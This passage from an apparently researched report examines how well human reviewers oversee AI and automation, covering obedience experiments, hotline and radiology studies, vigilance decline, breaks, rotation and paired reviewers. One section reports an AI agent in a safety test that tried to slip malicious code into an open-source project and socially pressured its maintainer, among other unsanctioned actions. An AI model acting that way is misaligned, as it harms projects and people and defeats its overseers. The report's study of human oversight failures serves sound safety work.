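Each participant read out questions and, after every wrong answer, pulled a lever to shock the other contestant, starting at 20 volts and ending at 460. The contestant was an actor and the shocks were fake. From 80 volts, participants heard grunts, then cries of pain, then pleas to stop. If they hesitated, the host told them to go on, with up to five set phrases, such as "we are taking all responsibility for this." Every participant would have noticed that something was wrong, so the experiment comes close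 to measuring refusal separately from noticing.

In the standard version, 81 per cent of participants finished the game. In another version, a production assistant ran on stage and asked for the game to stop because it was immoral. The host brushed the assistant aside, and 74 per cent still finished, which is not a significant difference. When the host left the stage early and left the players to continue alone, only two people out of seven finished.

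About eight months later, interviewers telephoned the participants for what looked like an unrelated opinion poll that included a personality questionnaire. Sixty-six people answered, all from versions in which the host had stayed. The more conscientious people had tended to give stronger shocks (correlation 0.34), and so had the more agreeable (0.26). The other three Big Five traits made almost no difference. People who placed themselves further to the left in politics tended to stop sooner.

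Bègue and colleagues had predicted the results for both traits. Agreeable people avoid upsetting others, and the host was standing next to them while the victim was out of sight. Conscientious people have a strong sense of duty, and the host kept telling them what the rules required.

Yuan and colleagues found that people low in these same two traits were more likely to become complacent. Choosing reviewers who will keep watching may therefore mean choosing the people who find it hardest to refuse.

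Both halves of that conclusion rest on very little evidence. Yuan and colleagues tested 48 people. The French study tested only 66, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.54 for conscientiousness and from 0.03 to 0.47 for agreeableness. After a standard correction for testing five traits, the conscientiousness result would remain statistically significant, but the agreeableness result would not. Bègue and colleagues also cite an experiment in which none of the standard personality measures predicted who would refuse or report an unethical request.

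The game also differs from review in that its rules required people to continue, while a reviewer's rules can require refusal, for example when someone asks to delete a database without a tested backup. A conscientious person might then refuse more readily than others, because refusing is the duty. No study described here has tested this, but it would cost an employer little to try and is more sensible than looking for disagreeable staff.

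The host's departure made a much bigger difference than anyone's personality. Seven people is a very small sample, but the result was similar to Milgram's when his experimenter left the room. The person who wants the work approved should therefore not be present, in the office or in a chat window, when the reviewer decides.

### A student, a maintainer and a persistent agent

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and put social pressure on the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve it. The maintainer refused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned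 action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and this case was the most serious.

Reuters (2026) traced the warning about the malicious change to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to. Replies to Demir's post argued in detail that the warning was wrong, and Demir thought human developers had written them. They "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone," Demir told Reuters. Demir stood by the warning after a chatbot confirmed the suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons."

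Demir had seen the problem but had no power to reject the change. The maintainer could reject it but might have missed the problem, so the refusal depended on an outsider being willing to speak up in public, at some risk of embarrassment in front of the employers Demir hoped to impress.

Demir also looked for evidence outside the argument. The chatbot had no part in the dispute, though it was not a fully independent check because Anthropic had made both it and the model behind the agent.

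This is one case, and it ended well. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the incidents, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

### Two workplaces where staff overruled the machine

Demir was a volunteer examining a single suspicious change. Two field studies looked at people whose daily jobs include overruling a machine.

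#### Wrong risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in most cases from 1 to 20. A technical fault then fed the tool some wrong data, so it sometimes showed workers the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have set up such an experiment on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

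The workers were good at spotting cases whose scores were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The findings support these decisions, as investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into and in 15 per cent of the rest.

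Scores that were too high are a harder test of refusal. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Workers still closed 34 per cent of these cases, and 43 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They overrode wrong labels more often than right ones, but the gap was modest, perhaps partly because most of the scoring errors were small and a worker has little reason to object to an 18 that should be a 17.

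Below the top scores, workers rarely corrected overestimates. The approval requirement can't explain this, because it applied only to the top scores, where workers did correct overestimates. Perhaps they were more afraid of overlooking a child in danger than of sending an investigator unnecessarily. If so, their willingness to overrule the machine depended on which mistake they feared more.

The study doesn't show that the workers realised the scores were wrong. Someone who ignored the score and relied on the telephone call would produce much the same figures. But the workers clearly didn't ignore the scores altogether, since before the tool arrived they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent. They also seem to have corrected many individual cases without discovering the fault behind them, much as the physicians who classified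 heart sounds rejected wrong answers without noticing that the AI had failed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed with county staff what had helped. The workers heard the allegation themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the county had the scoring tool. They had the authority to disagree with the score, although closing a mandatory case took a second signature. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so nobody knows which mattered most. The researchers also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived, who never had to read the records without it, would do as well.

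#### Three departments with the same right to disagree

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each of the three departments they studied had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. All the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's and were free to overrule it. In each department, the two opinions differed in most of the observed cases, but only the chest radiologists regularly investigated why.

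| Department | What radiologists could check the AI against | Time | Usual response when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Detailed CT scans viewable from many angles, earlier scans | Under pressure, but thought the extra time worthwhile | Examined the marked area, then accepted or overruled |
| Breast (cancer) | Mammograms, earlier images, health records | Less than three minutes per patient on average | Glanced at it, then dismissed it |
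| Children's (bone age) | One X-ray and a textbook | Under pressure | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their answer |

The AI marked three possible nodules that one chest radiologist had not. The radiologist examined each area on the scan, accepted two and rejected one. A doctor in the children's department who disagreed with the AI about a bone age had no second source to consult, because the tool might report 11 years and 8 months, while the textbook had only one picture for each year.

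The departments had equal authority, so authority alone does not explain why some refusals were careful. The breast radiologists were not afraid to overrule their AI and did so constantly, but out of habit. "I blow so many things off," one said. If the tool had found a cancer that the radiologist missed, a glance might not have revealed it.

Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term health records, so they could not tell which department's patients did better. The breast tool marked a great deal of harmless tissue, so dismissing most of its marks may have been right. Besides time and evidence, the researchers suggest that the radiologists' opinions of their tools help explain the difference between departments. The chest radiologists believed the AI detected things they missed, and one called it "mission-critical", while the breast radiologists thought theirs mostly repeated what they already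 knew.

Other radiologists have deferred to an AI far more easily. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities without AI. When an AI wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, the same radiologists missed between 20.7 and 33 per cent. So their profession alone does not fully explain why the radiologists in the field study were so independent.

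### When the refusal is the mistake

Some of the breast radiologists' dismissals may have come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing that it can be wrong, even if it is right more often than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as the opposite of automation bias. They cite research in which people knowingly accepted less accurate results in return for some control over them.

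In August 2026 four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this makes human review harmful in parts of medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their case. About 75 per cent of studies on the topic found algorithm aversion, which was strongest among highly trained experts. The authors also cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One author runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. Most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases.

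The arithmetic behind their argument is sound. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 diagnoses, 50 of them wrong, and a physician catches 30 per cent of the errors but overrules 5 per cent of the correct diagnoses. The physician corrects 15 diagnoses but makes about 48 correct ones wrong.

Reviewing an agent's actions is often different, because wrongly refusing an action does less harm than wrongly approving one. Overruling a correct diagnosis leaves the patient with a wrong one, whereas refusing a harmless command usually just delays it by ten minutes. If a bad approval does ten times as much harm as a needless refusal, then at the same rates, refusals prevent 150 units of harm and cause 48. The objection is therefore strongest when reviewers replace the AI's answer with their own, and weaker when they only delay an action until someone has checked it.

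#### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well.

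One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But this weak influence still changed the outcome. Without an AI, the professionals tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Their own tastes in applicants influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

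In signal detection terms, these overseers refused often but had almost no sensitivity to which AI warranted refusal. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the frequent refusals as algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

The payment also limits what the experiment can show. It rewarded people for picking good performers but not for being fair, so those who resisted the biased AI did so at their own expense. A bank that audited its loan officers for discrimination might see better results. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the project for the Commission, reasonably concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, but the experiment doesn't establish that overseers with clear instructions and a reason to follow them would fail as well.

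The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, most of whom lacked such instructions. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. They asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

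They also thought that they could judge an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities better than an AI could. That may be true, but people whose jobs an AI might take over also have a motive to believe it. An employer can test the belief by asking reviewers to record the reason for each refusal, then checking later whether refusals based on soft qualities turned out better than the AI's recommendations. If they did not, the reviewers were protecting their own role more than the applicants.

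### Who gets the blame for disagreeing

The recruiters risked a few euros. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may face a lawsuit.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes five versions of each story, one of which involved no AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the jurors either were or weren't told how often the AI was wrong.

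In the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The share was 72.9 per cent when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November 2026 report on this research (Bettelheim, 2026). In the cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

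So jurors were about 23 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed than when it had missed it too. The jurors heard only about radiologists who were wrong. Radiologists who correctly overrule a false alarm don't end up in court, but they get no credit for it either. For the radiologist, accepting an alarm leads to an extra scan that someone else pays for, while rejecting it carries a small risk of disaster.

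This pressure applies mainly to alarms. A radiologist who suspects a bleed after the AI has given the all-clear can order another test at little legal risk. The jury results therefore suggest that fear of liability will make doctors accept too many of an AI's warnings. Bettelheim reports that the researchers worry about this, which they call defensive medicine. For someone reviewing an AI agent's actions, refusing is usually the cautious choice, so fear of blame could instead lead to too many refusals, depending on whether the organisation punishes harm or delay.

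*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, also found that people judged physicians less harshly for accepting an AI's advice, even when that advice departed from standard care. But all these judgements come from members of the American public. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that some legal systems leave the question to court-appointed experts, who may see it differently. Most American malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers presumably have juries in mind when they negotiate.

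In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said its frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey can't show how often the worry or the second-guessing changed a diagnosis.

#### What lowered the blame

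Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they learned that 1 per cent of the AI's all-clears were mistaken. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks such figures correct a belief that AI gets everything right. Jurors may also have reasoned that if such a reliable system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. Fewer jurors also blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI when they knew that half of its alarms were false.

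The order of work also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, published in March 2026, reports a second experiment on the brain-bleed case, with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

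Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect reviewers from blame even where it doesn't improve their decisions. The experiment can't show whether the effect came from the early reading or from reading twice, and a second reading takes time that some reviewers, such as the breast radiologists, did not have. But a recorded first answer is at least evidence that the reviewer did their own thinking.

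Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association went further in November 2026, calling for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would help doctors who had followed a faulty AI, but unless it also covered those who overruled an AI in good faith, it would make disagreeing look even riskier by comparison.

Employers can change the balance without a new law. Few reviewers of AI agents will face a jury, but many will have to explain a decision to their manager after something goes wrong. Reviewers will learn to approve if the manager asks only about refusals that proved needless, and to refuse whatever they don't understand if the manager asks only about harm. They have less reason to develop either habit if the manager checks a random sample of both approvals and refusals and asks what the reviewer knew at the time.

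## Shift length, breaks and rotation

Even a reviewer who can recognise errors and is willing to refuse them has to keep doing so until the end of a shift. People detect less during a long spell of watching, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It occurs even when no automation is involved, whereas complacency grows out of experience with reliable automation. Someone who reviews an AI agent all afternoon is exposed to both.

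### How quickly detection falls

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance in 1948. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, report that the volunteers were clearly missing more of these steps after the first half hour. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. Researchers have since found a similar decline in jumping spiders, so the decline in people probably doesn't come from a lack of commitment to the job.

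How soon detection declines depends on the task, so half an hour is not a natural limit. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images appear for 0.8 seconds and people respond to the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. Detection falls within three minutes. An employer therefore can't take a safe session length from one job and apply it to another.

Short breaks can help. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched Mackworth's clock for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects and took up about a tenth of the working time.

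### Whether people see less or object less

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because of lower sensitivity or a higher threshold for refusing, and their false refusals help to show which. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad actions and refuses 10 per cent of good ones at the start of the day, but catches only 60 per cent of bad actions an hour later. If only the threshold has risen, the false refusal rate will drop to about 3 per cent. If sensitivity has fallen instead, the false refusal rate will stay at 10 per cent or rise.

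This test needs enough false refusals for a drop to be visible. If the reviewer refused only one good action in 1,000, a higher threshold would cut that to about one in 10,000. Over a session of 200 good actions, the employer would probably see no false refusals at either rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that most vigilance experiments have this problem, which helps explain why psychologists have argued about the cause for 60 years.

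The argument began in 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's thresholds rose, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that their sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s, most of the evidence supported the threshold explanation. Where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent, mainly in tasks where something new appeared at least every 2.5 seconds and people had to compare it with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

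Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such results are artefacts of low false alarm rates. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw some names of other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and these lures, they found that sensitivity had not fallen and only the threshold for responding had changed. Other researchers dispute how far this applies.

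A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming catches and refuses nothing, so in the data these lapses look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher threshold. This fits the studies cited by Gouraud and colleagues in which people's minds wandered more the longer they spent on a task. When researchers reanalysed one large set of experiments to allow for such lapses, the apparent fall in sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured falls in sensitivity are artefacts, but think this doesn't justify concluding that sensitivity never falls.

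So the higher threshold is the more consistent finding, and tiredness may not be the main cause. People often begin a session expecting more targets than there are, then adjust as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. It also fits a 1969 experiment in which targets made up between 2 and 36 per cent of displays. Thresholds rose more over time when targets were rarer, and sensitivity did not change. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, another review, describes a related view that motivation and effort, more than tired senses, make people stricter about what they report.

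This limits what a break can do, because a reviewer who has learned that bad actions are rare will still know it afterward. Breaks do restore detection in the laboratory, so learning can't be the whole explanation, but an employer shouldn't expect rest alone to return a reviewer's threshold to the level the company wants.

### The 20-minute limit for airport screeners

The best-known legal limit on continuous checking applies to airport staff who look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people screening cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then review none for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners can do other work during the 10 minutes, but the airport still needs three trained people to keep two screens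 staffed.

The EU adopted the limit as a precaution, and CASRA (2023), a Swiss group that studies airport security, says its basis is unclear. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested it with professional screeners in a 60-minute simulation. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it.

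Buser, Sterchi and colleagues (2019) describe a one-hour simulation with the same break schedule, probably the same experiment. They report that the screeners' response tendency (how readily they called a bag suspicious) shifted at the beginning of the task, so a break after 20 minutes would come too late to prevent the shift.

CASRA's *September 2024 publication on remote versus local cabin baggage screening* (2024) reports less reassuring results from a working airport. It compares screeners at the checkpoint with others who viewed the images from a separate room. Detection declined with time on task in both settings, and more so when the workload was high. The remote screeners, who worked away from the noise and the passengers, found more prohibited items but took longer.

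Both results could be right. Screeners in a one-hour simulation know that researchers are testing them, and they don't have to repeat the task later that day. CASRA's researchers similarly note that good results over one hour don't show that people should screen for an hour several times a day for months or years. The airport data also suggest that a time limit matters most when the queue is full. For someone approving an agent's actions, that would mean shorter sessions at busy times, when a manager will be most reluctant to allow them.

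### Three practices that share a name

"Rotation" can mean moving a person between tasks, having them do the same task with and without AI, or moving them from one AI system to another. These practices address different problems and have different drawbacks.

| Practice | What it should repair | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between different tasks | Attention that fades during one long task | The reviewer loses the thread of unfinished work |
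| Alternating AI-assisted and unassisted versions of one task | Neglect of the automation, and loss of skill | Unassisted work is slower, and switching can disrupt it |
| Moving between AI systems or agents | Too much trust in one familiar system | The reviewer's knowledge of that system's usual errors goes unused |

Mitchell and colleagues combine the first two in their recommendations for overseeing AI agents. They also recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that divide a long-running job among several people. They argue that such measures still work when the reviewer's judgement has deteriorated, because they don't rely on the reviewer to notice it. That is an advantage over advice to concentrate harder, which did not help Mackworth's volunteers. However, they based their argument on earlier research and did not test it on anyone.

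Employers need to know which problem a rotation is meant to solve. Moving a developer from reviewing one coding agent to reviewing another gives them no practice at writing code. A developer who switches from code review to customer support may come back more alert, but no better at spotting a faulty line of refund code.

### A short return to manual control

Alternation has the most direct experimental support of the three. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran three 30-minute sessions in the kind of flight simulation that had first revealed complacency, with automation managing the engines.

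In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the automation handled the engine task throughout.

All the groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did 10 minutes of manual work detected significantly more in the periods that followed. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the automation resumed, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last an afternoon or a week.

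The experiment also doesn't show why the manual spell worked. Rest can't be the reason, because taking over the engines gave people more to do. They may have paid more attention afterwards because they had been reading the engine gauges themselves, or because the change broke the monotony, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's volunteers. The experiment had no group that spent the 10 minutes on an unrelated task, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The reason matters to an employer, who could use almost any change of activity to break the monotony but would have to give reviewers unassisted work if the benefit came from doing the task themselves.

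#### Results that complicate the picture

*Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007) tested shorter and more frequent spells of manual control. Fifty-four students did four 25-minute sessions, and half of them took manual control for five minutes at a time, after about 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions while in control, but the benefit did not last once the automation resumed.

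Five minutes may be too short. The experiment was also small, with 27 people in each group, divided again among three levels of automation reliability, so it could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. Still, it tried to extend the 1996 result and did not find the lasting benefit that matters most to an employer. The 10-minute spell seems promising but not yet well enough supported to prescribe.

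Avril, Cegarra and colleagues found some support for this in eye movements. Their participants did three tasks at once, one of them automated, for 90 minutes. When the automation was perfectly reliable and never handed over control, people looked at the automated task less and less. Planned periods of manual control made this decline much smaller. But looking at a display more often does not guarantee catching more errors.

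The Polish colonoscopy doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, though not as a planned remedy, and their detection rate without it still fell. This doesn't directly conflict with the simulator experiments, which measured how well people monitored automation, not how well they worked without it. Alternating may keep reviewers alert to an agent's failures without giving them enough practice to maintain their own skill.

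#### The cost of switching

Switching between levels of automation can itself cause mistakes. A review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an experiment in which people played Tetris with and without software that showed where a falling block would land. Switching in either direction disrupted the mental rotation the game requires, though the switches followed a fixed schedule and so may have come at bad moments. In another experiment, with simulated ground vehicles, switching harmed performance when people were already busy.

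The timing may matter as much as the frequency. In a simulation of supervising several vehicles, people who chose when to change the level of automation performed better and felt more confident than people whose software changed it based on their performance. The people who chose also had a higher workload. A reviewer whose mind has wandered may not think to switch, so a sensible compromise would be for the employer to decide how often reviewers work unaided and let them choose when.

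When the NRC's researchers visited the reactor company NuScale in 2016, it planned to divide the automated start-up of a reactor into several sequences, with operators verifying the result of each before starting the next. It also planned for operators to do some normally automated tasks by hand from time to time, to preserve their skills. An agent's long coding job could have checkpoints like those in the reactor start-up. If reviewers changed over at a checkpoint, the new reviewer would take on a finished stage with a clear result and have less to reconstruct.

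### Moving to another task or another agent

The evidence for moving people between tasks is mostly indirect. It shows that interruptions help people watching for brief signals, but an interruption is not the same as an hour of other work. Timing also matters, because a second task draws attention away from the automation when a person does both at once. A reviewer may therefore benefit from answering support tickets between review sessions, but probably not during them.

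Switching tasks is more disruptive when the reviewer has more to remember. An airport screener can stop after any bag and start again with the next one. A developer halfway through reviewing an agent's change to a billing system has to remember what the change was for, what the agent has already tried and which parts still look doubtful. If recalling all that takes 15 minutes and the developer switches tasks every hour, a quarter of the time is lost. For this kind of work, a few minutes away from the screen between reviews makes more sense than rotating people by the clock.

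No experiment described here tested moving reviewers between AI agents. People in the original complacency experiment caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, so a reviewer who moves between agents with different failure rates might be slower to settle into a routine. But among GitHub reviewers who had worked with more than one coding agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the agents. If the rise reflects a general habit of approving, reviewers will keep that habit when they switch agents.

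Rotation also loses some of what reviewers have learned. A developer may know that a particular agent tends to forget technical decisions made a few hours earlier, which a newcomer wouldn't know to look for. The outgoing reviewer can pass on a written list of such faults, but it won't include the ones they have stopped noticing. The best reason to rotate is that a newcomer might question those, but they need to know enough about the work to find them odd.

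### How far the results apply to AI agents

Reviewers who answer permission prompts do the work most like that of screeners and simulator pilots. The prompts arrive one after another, each needs a quick yes or no, and few are dangerous. But hardly any reviewer of AI agents faces a new prompt every 2.5 seconds, the pace at which the older experiments most often found lower sensitivity. A higher threshold for flagging actions and inattention are therefore likelier problems than lower sensitivity.

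Code review is a much poorer match for the vigilance experiments. In most of them the target disappears within moments, while a faulty line of code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signal stays in view. If that holds for code, a reviewer who misses a fault late in the day is more likely to have cut the search short than to have lost the ability to see it. The time spent on each change would then be better to monitor than the length of the shift. But reading code is also far harder than watching a dial, and a tired reviewer may understand less of it however long they look.

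Mitchell and colleagues cite first-hand accounts from people who supervise coding agents. One called the work "stultifying", and another described having to "babysit the outputs". These accounts make boredom and fatigue plausible, but they come from people who chose to write about their experience. They can't show how common the problem is, or whether those who felt worn out missed more errors than others.

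Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, and then their catch rate fell. Breaks can prevent that decline. But as a rough estimate, even if perfectly timed breaks had kept every tester at the early rate, they would still have approved about five dangerous commands in six.

None of the research described here tested any of the three kinds of rotation on people who review AI agents. The evidence for short sessions and regular unassisted work comes from students in simulators, airport screeners and laboratory volunteers. It is good enough to justify small measures, such as a few minutes' pause between batches of approvals, but not a rota that takes reviewers off work they understand.

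A team could easily test such measures on itself. For a couple of months, it could randomly assign sessions of 20, 40 and 60 minutes and record how long each reviewer had been working at every decision. It would need to know which actions were really bad, for example by planting some errors, and to count false refusals as well as catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break or a change of task. This resembles the 1996 experiment, in which one group took back control of the engines only if their monitoring had slipped. That group improved about as reliably as the one in which everybody had to switch.

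## Second reviewers, accountability and separated roles

Employers use breaks and rotation to keep a reviewer alert. They can also add a second reviewer, hoping each will catch what the other misses.

A second reviewer would catch many of the bad actions the first one misses if their misses were unrelated. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 per cent of bad actions. Both would miss the same one only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they would catch 91 per cent. A third such reviewer would raise this to about 97 per cent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same calculation but points out that people who check the same work are rarely independent of each other.

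The pair will also refuse more good actions, because either reviewer can stop one. If each refuses 2 per cent of good actions, as reviewer C did in the earlier example, the pair refuses about 4 per cent. That is still better than C could do alone, since C would have to refuse about 10 per cent of good actions to catch 90 per cent of bad ones. But if the company blocks an action only when both reviewers object, the pair catches just 49 per cent of the bad ones.

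### Why two people miss the same errors

The gain depends on how often the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed:

pair's catch rate = 1 − (first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on those same errors)

If the first reviewer misses 30 per cent of bad AI actions and the second misses half of those, the pair catches 85 per cent. If the second misses all of them, the pair catches 70 per cent, and the company pays for a second reviewer without catching any more than the first would alone.

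Two reviewers who never speak can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer catches 95 per cent of an agent's easy bad actions and 45 per cent of its hard ones, and that half are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer catches 70 per cent overall, but the pair catches about 85 per cent, rather than the 91 per cent expected if their misses were independent. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person in 12 repaired the timetable error. If two such people worked separately, at least one would repair it about 16 per cent of the time.

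Two reviewers are more likely to miss the same faults when they rely on the same information or have both come to trust the agent. If both read the agent's summary instead of its code, neither will find a fault that the summary leaves out. If both have watched the agent succeed for six months, they will probably skim the same kinds of change. A second reviewer is more useful to a company if they know something different from the first. For example, an accountant could check billing code alongside a developer.

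Reviewers may also put in less effort because they know someone else is checking the same work. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means working less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone. Cymek cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled less hard on a rope, when others did it with them.

### Pairs who watched at the same time

High-hazard industries rely heavily on two-person checks. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people have confidence in these checks despite a lack of supporting evidence. Some of the existing evidence is discouraging.

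Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss an event that the automation had failed to flag, and just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged events. That difference makes sense, because trained people can check an instruction when they receive one, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm is missing.

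Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) gives a likely reason why pairs do badly. People who monitored an automated system with a partner, and did not expect feedback on their own performance, cross-checked it less than people working alone. They found 25 per cent fewer of its failures, and the pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better.

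Besides loafing, the pairs in the experiment probably missed many of the same failures. Even if loafing cut each reviewer's catch rate by a quarter, from 70 to 52.5 per cent, two reviewers whose misses were unrelated would still catch about 77 per cent between them.

### Whether the second reviewer should see the first one's verdict

Reviewers of AI often work one after the other, and Cymek's 2024 experiments tested this arrangement. People searched 320 imitation mammograms for a letter E hidden among Fs and visual noise. A tenth of the images contained one. People had to move a small window over each blurred image to sharpen it, so the software could record how much they inspected and for how long.

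In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector in a pair saw the other's marks. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent or so expected from combining two people's solo results. The pairs showed no sign of loafing. They raised more false alarms, but only about three in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone.

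In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three quarters of the images, then to miss all nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Seconds per image | Unmarked targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
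| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector, shown marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

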